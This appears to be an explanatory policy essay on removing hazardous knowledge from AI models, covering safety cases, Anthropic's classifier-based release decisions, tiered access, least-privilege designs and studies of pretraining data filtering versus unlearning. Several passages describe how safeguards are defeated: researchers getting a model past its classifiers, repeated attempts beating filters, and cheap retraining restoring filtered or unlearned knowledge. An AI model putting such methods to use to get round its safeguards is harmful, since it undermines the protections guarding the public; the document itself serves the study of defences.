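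The EU code gives the most support to removing hazards. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its examples of safety mitigations start with filtering and cleaning training data, and later include monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. The order is not a ranking, and a company that signs the code can skip data filtering if its other measures make the risk acceptable.

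### Criticism from safety engineers

AI companies generally discover a dangerous ability by testing a finished model, long after safety engineers would have considered removing the ability. Feakins and colleagues' complaint about neglected design choices and Khlaaf's complaint about models without a defined use both apply to this sequence.

Safety cases have also failed in industries with far more experience of writing them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for 30 years, and treated the safety case as a way to document this.

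An AI company that has just paid for a training run has a strong motive to make the same mistake. It chooses which attackers to consider, estimates how much its own safeguards achieve, and decides whether the result is good enough. Anthropic is candid about the weak points in its ASL-3 argument, but it still has this conflict of interest. Its current policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for a review.

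Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects disputes over whether governments should block a model to be unavoidable, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, still wants governments to have the power to block models, since the alternative is trusting companies to judge their own activities. But it would rather limit the computing power companies spend on AI research than make each new model wait for a satisfactory safety case.

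### Testing before and after mitigation

Outsiders could judge a safety case more easily if companies published test results from before and after mitigation. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen et al., 2025) argues that either result alone can mislead, and finds that companies rarely tested both versions of a model.

For example, testers might put 1,000 harmful requests to each of two models:

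| | Harmful answers without safeguards | Harmful answers with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 1 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 |

If the companies publish only the last column, the models look equally safe, even though an attacker who disables the safeguards would get 900 harmful answers from Model A and 2 from Model B. Model A's safety case relies on a mitigation credit of 899 answers, so a regulator should examine its safeguards much more closely than Model B's. Publishing only the first column would be unfair to Model A's developer, whose safeguards may be excellent.

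OpenAI's original 2023 framework scored models before and after mitigation. Anthropic's virus-planning experiment made a similar comparison by including a model without safeguards, which makes it much more persuasive. Without that comparison, nobody could have told whether the safeguards had worked or the model had never been able to help.

Companies may worry that thieves would learn from an unguarded model's results which weights are worth stealing. They can reduce this problem by publishing overall scores and sharing the questions and answers only with regulators. The extra testing also costs money, but a company that follows its own framework has probably already tested for the dangerous ability.

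However, before-and-after testing doesn't show whether the hazard was necessary. To show that, a company would also need results from a model trained without the hazardous material. The same comparison can show whether a model needs personal data.

### Outcomes or means

Companies reply that the outcome matters more than how they achieve it. If safeguards make a model as safe as removing the knowledge would, requiring removal could take away useful abilities without making the model safer. Technology also changes quickly, so a list of compulsory measures can become outdated. In 2024 Anthropic made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" for this reason. In its current policy, Anthropic describes fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid" and considers what kind of argument a developer should make instead.

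Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. That is true of a model that has the knowledge, but Amodei doesn't mention here that misuse also depends on what the model learned.

Flexibility is a good argument against prescribing a particular filter or a fixed amount of testing, because it would let developers use better methods as they appear, including better ways to remove hazards. It is a weaker argument against requiring developers to consider removal, because they can consider it and still choose safeguards, as British and American industrial safety rules allow.

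The appeal to outcomes also assumes that someone can measure them. Anthropic's ASL-3 report states that nobody can yet confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons. Anthropic therefore judges its safeguards by whether they put significant obstacles in an attacker's way, which is a test of means rather than outcomes. If outcomes are that uncertain, a developer can't easily show that keeping a hazard behind safeguards is as safe as leaving it out.

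Competition gives Anthropic another reason to avoid fixed commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company's first policy promised a pause if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place in time. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. That argument might justify releasing a model with more residual risk than Anthropic would like, but it does little to justify keeping hazardous knowledge that no customer wants. Removing that knowledge wouldn't put Anthropic behind its competitors in selling models that write letters and code, unless the filtering were slow or damaged the model.

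### The November 2026 release pause

Much of a safety case can rest on one mitigation, as Anthropic's recent experience shows. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause had already delayed some launches. Anthropic separately decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) attributes to work on security and alignment.

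Anthropic describes its safeguards as defence in depth, meaning that each layer catches what the others miss. But the layers don't contribute equally, and several exist mainly to find and repair failures in the classifiers. Suppose an unguarded model carries 1,000 units of risk. Refusals stop half, classifiers stop 99 per cent of the rest, and monitoring stops 80 per cent of what remains, so 1 unit gets through. If a more capable model or a cleverer attacker reduces the share that classifiers stop to 90 per cent, 10 units get through, even if the other layers work as well as before. In practice monitoring might work less well, because the people doing it would have ten times as much misuse to deal with.

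The pause is evidence both for and against relying on safeguard arguments. Anthropic checked its main safeguard, found it inadequate and gave up launches, which is how the last step of the sequence is supposed to work. It also seems to have applied a higher standard than its own policy's minimum, which is that classifiers be at least as robust as its first ones. Classifiers could meet that minimum and still be too weak for a more capable model.

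But everyone who wanted the new models for harmless work has to wait for the classifiers too. Removing knowledge that the models never needed could have made the release less dependent on the classifiers that guard it. Removing hacking knowledge, though, might also remove useful programming skills. Anthropic had faced that problem earlier in the year with Claude Fable 5. As Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out, it had judged the version without safeguards, Mythos 5, too great a cyber risk for public release. Fable's safety therefore depended on how well its safeguards resisted jailbreaks.

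Anthropic's policy allows the company to pause at any time but requires a pause only in a few situations involving competitors. It also doesn't give a figure for how well the classifiers must perform, so Anthropic will largely decide for itself when they are good enough for it to resume.

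## Who decides whether a general-purpose model needs a capability?

At present the developer decides, and seldom has to explain the decision. Whether a system needs a capability depends on its purpose, and a general-purpose model is meant for almost anything. Software that reads parcel labels doesn't need to know virology, but a chatbot might, because some of its customers are virologists. By the same reasoning, it might need nearly every capability with a legitimate use.

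Regulators have the same difficulty. When a company builds a tool to screen job applicants, everyone knows what the tool should do and can test whether it does it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that general-purpose models have no such shared purpose. Regulators who write rules for the models themselves therefore rely on properties such as size and computing power, which are often poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses, which suits hiring or lending because an identifiable company uses the model. This approach works much less well for weapons, because criminals won't register their use with anyone and the developer's choices are among the few things a regulator can influence.

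A regulator could judge need without an agreed purpose in at least three ways. It could hold developers to a purpose they state in advance, ask what honest users would lose without the ability, or judge need separately for each group of users.

### A purpose stated in advance

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) argue for *purpose limitation* for models. Developers would state a model's purpose before training, and nobody could train, use or pass on the model except for the purposes for which the training data was collected. In their example, a university hospital trains a model to detect depression from recordings of its patients' voices, and an insurer then buys the model and runs it on people who phone for a quote. If the model contains only anonymous data, European data protection law does little to stop the sale.

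Developers would also have to consider, before training, the model's other possible uses, including unintended ones. If any were high-risk, the developers would register the model with a public authority. The authority could forbid them to publish the weights and make them offer access through their own service instead.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would let a supervisory authority decide a system's purpose, after looking at how people might use it, because they don't trust developers to define it alone. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is whatever its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a provider could describe a harmless purpose to avoid stricter rules.

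Their main worry is that someone will move a useful ability to a harmful setting, whereas nobody wanted a homework assistant to know weapons chemistry. But a stated purpose helps in that case too. If the invented chatbot company writes down "letters, code and school homework", weapons chemistry and most advanced virology fail the test. A purpose of "any lawful task" would exclude almost nothing, since even weapons chemistry has a lawful use in weapons inspection.

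Developers will prefer the second wording. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves call the GDPR's existing purpose rule "rather toothless", partly because companies judge for themselves whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. Web text creates a further problem because the people who wrote it had countless purposes. If the relevant purpose is the scraper's, the scraper can say it collected the text to train a general-purpose model.

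A purpose limit also depends on users choosing to obey it. An insurer might respect the limit on a published model, but a terrorist who downloads the weights won't. The stated purpose helps prevent weapons misuse mainly when the developer is choosing the training data.

It may be easier to state what a general-purpose model is not for than what it is for. AI companies already list forbidden uses in their usage policies, and a regulator could ask why a model needs knowledge that serves only those uses. That question would not apply to knowledge of ransomware, which security teams need to stop attacks.

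### What honest users would lose

A developer can also ask who would be worse off if the model lacked the capability. The forum post *On excluding dangerous information from training* applies this test to hacking, arguing that most legitimate uses don't require offensive security knowledge, that the knowledge is fairly self-contained, and that professionals who need it could train narrower models.

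A commenter objected that a model with no security knowledge would write insecure code, and that users in a hurry would ignore any warning about it. The author replied that writing safe code requires different knowledge from attacking it. Programmers have to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them. Most don't need to know how attackers get past an operating system's defences, because the compiler and the operating system handle those defences automatically. A list of the specific flaws researchers found last year doesn't help anyone write new code either.

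The reply is persuasive about those items, and it shows that need should be judged for specific capabilities. Someone can say who uses a particular exploit technique and for what, but "cybersecurity" is too broad to call needed or unneeded.

More recent models weaken the claim that hacking ability is self-contained. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security tasks. If so, a developer who left out every hacking manual might still produce a model that hacks well, and removing the remaining ability could make the model worse at programming. The manuals may still contribute, because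 a model can read a great deal about security in pretraining without ever practising a security task.

### From Glasswing to general release

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it, through Project Glasswing, to technology companies such as Microsoft and Cisco and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time of the expansion. Building models without this ability would mean losing a large defensive benefit, which counts against any proposal to do so.

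On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5, with its safeguards against hacking lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told. According to early figures in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. In the other sessions, Fable performed practically as well as Mythos.

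This is some of the best public evidence on what ordinary users need. If the weaker model gives no answers in more than 95 per cent of sessions, most people rarely ask for anything near the guarded abilities. Those who do ask get Opus's answer instead of Fable's, and for many questions the difference will be small.

The figure may overstate the need, because some of the flagged requests were harmless ones that the classifiers misjudged. It may also understate the need, because people who expect a block take their work elsewhere, and a programmer whose session never triggered a classifier might still have received better code from a model that understands attacks. A small share of sessions could also include the most valuable ones, such as a laboratory's work on a vaccine.

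Routing also burdens people who never wanted the ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to stop many requests it knew were probably harmless, as a safety margin. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws despite the classifiers, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both versions for more than two weeks. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. A developer who counts what users would lose without a dangerous ability should also count the harmless work that its safeguards disrupt.

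### Need by user group

A capability that specialists need doesn't have to be available to everyone. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company reorganised access to its models' hacking abilities into three tiers in October 2026.

| Tier | Who it is for | What applicants have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, maintainers of open-source software, individual researchers | Their identity, the security work they do, and basic security controls for organisations |
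| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission | Evidence such as professional accreditation or past test reports |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids | Permission to test such systems, and what they can't do with Red Team Access |

The guidance for companies with several tiers ends with "No grant: everyone else." The condition for Specialized Access is a necessity test because, as under the GDPR, the applicant has to explain why a lesser option would not be enough.

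Anthropic runs this test itself, and the US government is involved in reviews for the top tier. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI vets security researchers in a similar way. This arrangement is uncomfortable because a private company can decide which of two competing security firms gets the better tools. Published criteria help, and Anthropic's are fairly specific, but an outside body that could hear complaints would help more.

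The tiers determine who may use the ability, but not which model has to contain it. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so a schoolchild who uses Fable is talking to a model that can break into computers, with classifiers in between. A penetration tester's need for the ability justifies having it in Mythos, but does not by itself justify having it in Fable.

### Least privilege inside a model

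In computer security, the rule of *least privilege* gives each user or program only the access its task requires. For example, a payroll program can read salaries but not medical records. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) try to apply this rule inside a language model. They use "privilege" to mean the internal computations the model can reach while it answers a request, rather than the files or tools it can open.

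The design has three parts. A monitor gathers signals about the request, possibly including the user's role. An allocator uses these signals to choose a privilege level. An enforcer then restricts the model's calculations to that level for that request.

The enforcer works on the large grids of numbers, called matrices, that make up most of a model. Rauba and colleagues replace selected matrices with a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order:

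W(k) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bₖaₖ

Each piece is a column of numbers, b, multiplied by a row of numbers, a, and the privilege level k is the number of pieces in use. At the highest level, the sum of the pieces closely matches the original matrix. Lower levels leave out the later pieces, so the matrix can do less. Cutting pieces from an ordinary model ruins it, so Rauba and colleagues train the model further. Each training step uses both the full sum and a shorter one of random length, so that the early pieces work without the later ones.

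They tested this on small models, with between half a billion and about a billion weights. In one task, a model had to say whether a string of letters contained a shorter string. The results for the smallest model, averaged over three accuracy targets, were:

| How the allocator set the level | Average pieces in use | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest | 896 | 100% |
| Always the lowest | 56 | 78% |
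| One fixed level, chosen in advance | 299 | 93% |
| Start at the lowest and step up when the model is unsure | 178 | 90% |

The stepwise method kept 90 per cent accuracy with a fifth of the pieces. Another model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored at least 96 per cent on all three of the study's puzzle tasks at its lowest privilege level, with about 6 per cent of the pieces. Low privilege hardly reduced its ability, so a developer can't assume that a model with few pieces in use is harmless.

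The stepwise method would also be wrong for dangerous knowledge. It raises the privilege level when the model is unsure, so if the model couldn't answer a question about nerve agents at low privilege, the method would give it more. A safety system has to base the decision on who is asking and why. Rauba and colleagues' design allows for that, but in their experiments the allocator received only the prompt.

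In a more relevant experiment, researchers found combinations of parts of a model that they could cut back to lower its exam scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while its scores in other subjects held up. This is encouraging, but suppressing a whole subject is much too coarse for a public chatbot, whose customers need ordinary chemistry. The developer would have to suppress the model's knowledge of weapons production and keep its knowledge of the reactions in a school textbook.

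Rauba and colleagues used bracket-matching puzzles to test whether an ability is gone at low privilege or only out of reach. They told a model to refuse to answer and write a poem about the moon instead, then trained a simple decoder to read the right answer from the model's internal activity. At high privilege the decoder succeeded, so the refusal had only hidden the answer. With 64 pieces or fewer, the decoder did little better than guessing, which suggests that the model was no longer working out the answer. They did not run this test on the suppressed chemistry.

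Even in the best case, the ability is unreachable only for that request. The pieces stay in storage, and the design is meant to let whoever runs the model switch them back on. Someone who steals the whole model gets all of them, and a user who deceives the allocator might too. Rauba and colleagues warn that clever prompting or further training may also recover suppressed abilities.

Least privilege is therefore a mitigation, though it could be a stronger one than output filtering. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a filter, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition wouldn't help if the model couldn't do the necessary computation at the user's access level, but no one has yet shown that hazardous knowledge in a large model can be restricted this way.

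### The developer's own need

Developers have their own need for hazardous capabilities. Someone building a classifier to catch questions about nerve agents has to know what such questions look like, and probably wants a model that can generate thousands of variations. Testers also want a helpful-only model.

These are good reasons for a developer to have the knowledge somewhere, but not for the public model to have it, because the knowledge can be kept in a separate system, as Fable's classifiers are separate from Fable. A developer could keep a capable model in-house to write test questions and let only a few authorised staff use it. To check that the public model lacks an ability, testers need questions and an expert's marking scheme, but the model doesn't need to have studied either.

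A public model has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it, as the developer might point out, but recognising the request takes much less knowledge than fulfilling it. A pharmacist's assistant, for example, can learn which purchases to report without learning how to make a bomb.

Cost is a better defence for keeping hazardous knowledge in the public model. One model with two sets of safeguards is cheaper and simpler to update than two models. A developer might reduce the cost of two models by training the common model without the hazardous material, then training a copy further on that material for specialists and internal tests. Whether the common model would stay useful and still lack the hazardous knowledge is a technical question. But a developer that keeps the knowledge in the public model to save money should say so in its safety case instead of citing its safety team's needs.

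### Weapons, viruses and software flaws

The three ways of judging need give fairly consistent answers when the capability is specific enough.

| | Weapons production detail | General virology | Finding software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does a purpose of letters, code and homework call for it?** | No | The basics | Much of it, for debugging |
| **Who would lose if it were absent?** | A few specialists | Students, patients, doctors and researchers | Programmers, and everyone who relies on their software |
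| **Can a developer separate the users who need it?** | Yes | For advanced work, mostly | Only for the most aggressive uses |

Knowledge of how to produce chemical or biological weapons is the easiest capability to call unneeded. Few people have a legitimate use for it, and most of them work for institutions that could obtain a restricted model. A company that blocks questions about biological weapons, as Anthropic does, also has little ground for saying that its public product needs to answer them. The remaining arguments for keeping the capability concern the cost of removing it and the damage to related knowledge.

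General virology is harder to judge because it ranges from explaining how a vaccine works to redesigning a virus. Mythos 5 did well at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies, even though Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A homework assistant needs to explain vaccines, not design viral shells.

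Anthropic struggled to draw that line. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later rewrote the classifier's rules, with advice from outside experts, to let more harmless requests through. It defends the broad initial rules by arguing that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This suggests that people can separate basic from hazardous virology, but only with detailed work by experts. A developer who wanted to filter training data would need much the same expertise before training began.

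Finding software flaws is the hardest hazardous capability to call unneeded. A programmer who asks why a program crashes may be asking about a mistake that would let an attacker in. Anthropic's access rules reflect this by letting anyone use its generally available models to review code and patch known problems without applying for an access tier. The ability also seems to grow out of coding skill that customers pay for. A developer can reasonably keep it, and the question is then whether the safeguards are good enough.

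Some hacking abilities can still be separated from ordinary programming. Ready-made attacks on known flaws, for example, help attackers far more than they help someone building a website. Anthropic expects cheap models with powerful hacking abilities to arrive soon, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. This strengthens the case for giving defenders the best tools, because attackers will have good ones too. It is a much weaker reason for a general chatbot to be able to carry out an attack from start to finish.

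## Can dangerous knowledge be left out without losing useful abilities?

It can in small models, at least for broad subjects such as medicine or the biology of dangerous pathogens. When researchers left such subjects out of the training data, the models did worse on questions about them but about as well on most other tests. But these models were far smaller than the ones companies sell, and it is less clear whether a developer could remove something as narrow as weapons chemistry without losing related chemistry.

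### Deep Ignorance

For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text filtered so that they would know little about biological threats. To measure that knowledge safely, they used WMDP, a public test whose biology questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need but harmless in itself.

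The full filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list, which a language model had drawn up from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

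The classifier used about 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model, because it was small and read only about one document in twelve.

EleutherAI also tested a cruder "strong" filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which amounted to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main dataset. A "weak" filter treated the main dataset the same way but used the classifier on a smaller, higher-quality dataset that came last in training. The classifier kept nearly half of the documents that the keywords had flagged in that smaller dataset.

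The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options. They also scored below the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. EleutherAI found no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

That is a good result for such an imprecise filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter had 98 per cent recall and 44 per cent precision. If a dataset held 100,000 hazardous documents, a filter with those rates would remove 98,000 of them, along with about 125,000 harmless ones. General tests, such as those of common sense, may not reveal what the model lost with the harmless documents, but a vaccine researcher could notice the gaps.

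EleutherAI then trained the filtered models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps of training, or about 305 million tokens. Defences that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge.

The filter's protection is much less impressive when measured in money. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable text. The attacker needed only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training run.

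EleutherAI thinks finding the text may be the harder part, and notes that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. An attacker could also run a similar filter over public web text and keep what it flags. EleutherAI's filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors, which would cost around $11,500 at $4 per processor-hour. This is still a real obstacle for a novice, who would also have to know how to train a model, but not for a well-funded group.

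The experiment covered one subject and one size of model. EleutherAI trained the models only until the unfiltered one got about half of the WMDP biology questions right, so none of them would have been much use to a weapon-maker. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the models were not reliably harder to corrupt. EleutherAI's explanation is that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

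### Anthropic's 33 per cent

Chen and colleagues also used WMDP to compare models trained with and without their weapons filter. The unfiltered model answered 33.7 per cent of the questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8 per cent. Anthropic reports this as a 33 per cent reduction, although the scores are only 2.9 percentage points apart.

The larger figure allows for guessing. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25 per cent. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above that level and the filtered one was 5.8 points above it:

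(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model therefore kept about 67 per cent of the above-chance score. Counting only the score above chance is sensible because no filter can stop a model from guessing.

Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses the rest. It would have to know about 116 answers out of 1,000 to score 33.7 per cent, and about 77 to score 30.8 per cent. The filter removed a fair share of the hazardous knowledge, but there was very little to remove. Each score also has a margin of error of 0.4 points, which matters because the higher score is only 8.7 points above chance. Within those margins, the reduction in knowledge could be anywhere from 25 to 41 per cent.

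We can learn little about a strong model from a weak baseline like this. If a model that scored 85 per cent also lost a third of its above-chance score, it would still score 65 per cent and could be quite dangerous. But there is no particular reason to expect a stronger model to lose the same proportion. It might lose less if it could work out more of the missing material from ordinary chemistry, or more if more of its score depended on specialised documents that a weaker model had read but barely learned from.

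The evidence on useful abilities is more encouraging. Anthropic found no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose, or school and university questions on chemistry and biology. Mathematics results were noisy, improving at some filter settings and worsening at others. Chemistry and biology scores fell most when the filter was too aggressive. The main result comes from one setting that did well on both the harmful and the harmless tests, and choosing a setting after seeing the scores tends to make it look better than it is.

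The study also shows that it is hard to predict whether a filter will work. Anthropic tried six kinds of classifier and scored all but one of them on artificial documents. A large model given written instructions scored best. But when Anthropic used this model to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. Anthropic suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A developer would have missed this problem without training a model on the filtered data.

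Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge. Their filter also had a smaller effect than EleutherAI's, perhaps partly because EleutherAI deliberately removed too much biology rather than too little.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A travel guide might contain one paragraph on treating malaria. If a developer wants a model without medical knowledge, a document filter has to keep the paragraph or remove the whole guide. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens, so the model could still learn from the rest of each document.

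They tried two ways of doing this. With *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens as context, but training never corrects its predictions of them, so it gets no direct practice in producing them. With *removal*, a blank marker also replaces each of these tokens, so the model never sees them. Removal is more thorough, but it leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

The classifier has to judge words in context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. Rathi and Radford used a tool that splits a larger model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as references to health, and labelled tokens as medical if they strongly activated at least two medical features. They also labelled neighbouring words, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". They then used these labels to train a small classifier that needs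 little compute.

The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could only afford small models, which are bad at dangerous tasks with or without a filter but can learn some medicine. They tried to remove medicine and keep biology, much as a developer might want to remove weapons production and keep chemistry.

The largest models tested had 1.8 billion weights. At that size, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the ratio was about one thirtieth. Models improve slowly as developers add computation, so a 7,000-fold difference in computation does not mean that the model knew 7,000 times less medicine.

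The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The models also wrote their own answers to common health questions. One answer from a token-filtered model began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another AI model judged the token-filtered models' answers to be at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

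Token filtering did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge, which supports the idea behind the method. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then gets worse at everything.

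Medical knowledge may be easier to leave out than weapons knowledge. Medicine is a large subject with its own vocabulary, while many of the words and reactions in a recipe for a nerve agent also appear in harmless chemistry. Rathi and Radford also used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and the developer of a frontier model has no such model to use.

### Refusing without knowing

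Leaving out dangerous knowledge could make a model less likely to refuse dangerous questions. A model that has never read about nerve agents, for example, might not recognise a question about them. Earlier studies found a similar effect with toxic language, where models that had read less of it were worse at identifying it.

Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

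Their explanation is that a filtered model can tell familiar material from unfamiliar material, which is enough for it to refuse a whole missing subject, but can't make finer distinctions within that subject. Their filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removes detailed virology could probably still teach a model to refuse virology questions. Teaching it to refuse questions about enhancing a virus while answering questions about vaccines would be harder if its training data covered neither.

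These results come from small models and ordinary health questions, not from people trying to disguise what they want.

### Larger models

So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has grown as the models get larger. This is evidence against the concern that filtering works only because small models learn so little anyway.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared language models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind on the removed subjects but stayed close to the unfiltered ones on the rest. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn facts about a subject, which are in the documents that the filter removed.

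The study of protein models found the same trend in a different kind of AI. These models predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words, and some were trained without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how a mutation would affect a protein. As they grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

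| Study | Weights | What the filter removed | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | One size only |
| Chen and colleagues | One "medium" size | Weapons information | One size only |
| Token-level filtering | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | Stronger |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Technical subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics | Stronger |
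| Protein models | 8 million to 3 billion | Viral proteins | Stronger |

The average result in the protein study is misleading because the filter's effect varied between virus families. It mainly damaged predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On mutations in the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one, so the filter would have been of very little use to someone worried about a flu pandemic.

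Restoring the lost performance through further training on viral proteins was also cheap, costing only $47 to $79 in computing time even for the largest model. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. Because retraining costs so little, filtering alone is a poor justification when the missing data is public.

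Nobody has shown that these results hold at frontier scale. The trends in the table stop at 5 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues trained each model of 2 billion or more only once. The tests of further training also used only small models. We therefore don't know how much weapons knowledge a frontier model would lose through filtering, or whether it would remain as good at difficult chemistry and biology.

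The trend could even reverse. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip past a filter. It might also work out the skill from harmless material. Mythos 5's untaught skill with viral shells is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Frontier models also undergo long reinforcement learning on scientific and programming problems, which none of these experiments included.

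### Why unlearning is less reliable

Unlearning would be much more convenient than filtering the training data, because a developer could apply it to a finished model. But by then the hazardous knowledge is spread across weights that the model also needs for other text. A small adjustment can stop the model from using the knowledge, but an equally small one can undo that.

A common method called RMU trains a model so that hazardous text produces something like random noise in its internal activity, while harmless text produces the usual activity. Shilov and colleagues used RMU to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, then taught it biology again. It caught up with the unfiltered model within 50 training steps. Models that had never read the biology articles took 325 to 350 steps.

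The advantage varies widely between studies. EleutherAI found filtering more than ten times as durable as the best defences added after pretraining. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token removal was about 13 times as durable as RMU, but document filtering was only 1.5 times as durable. These results all favour filtering, but a developer can't count on a tenfold advantage from any given filter.

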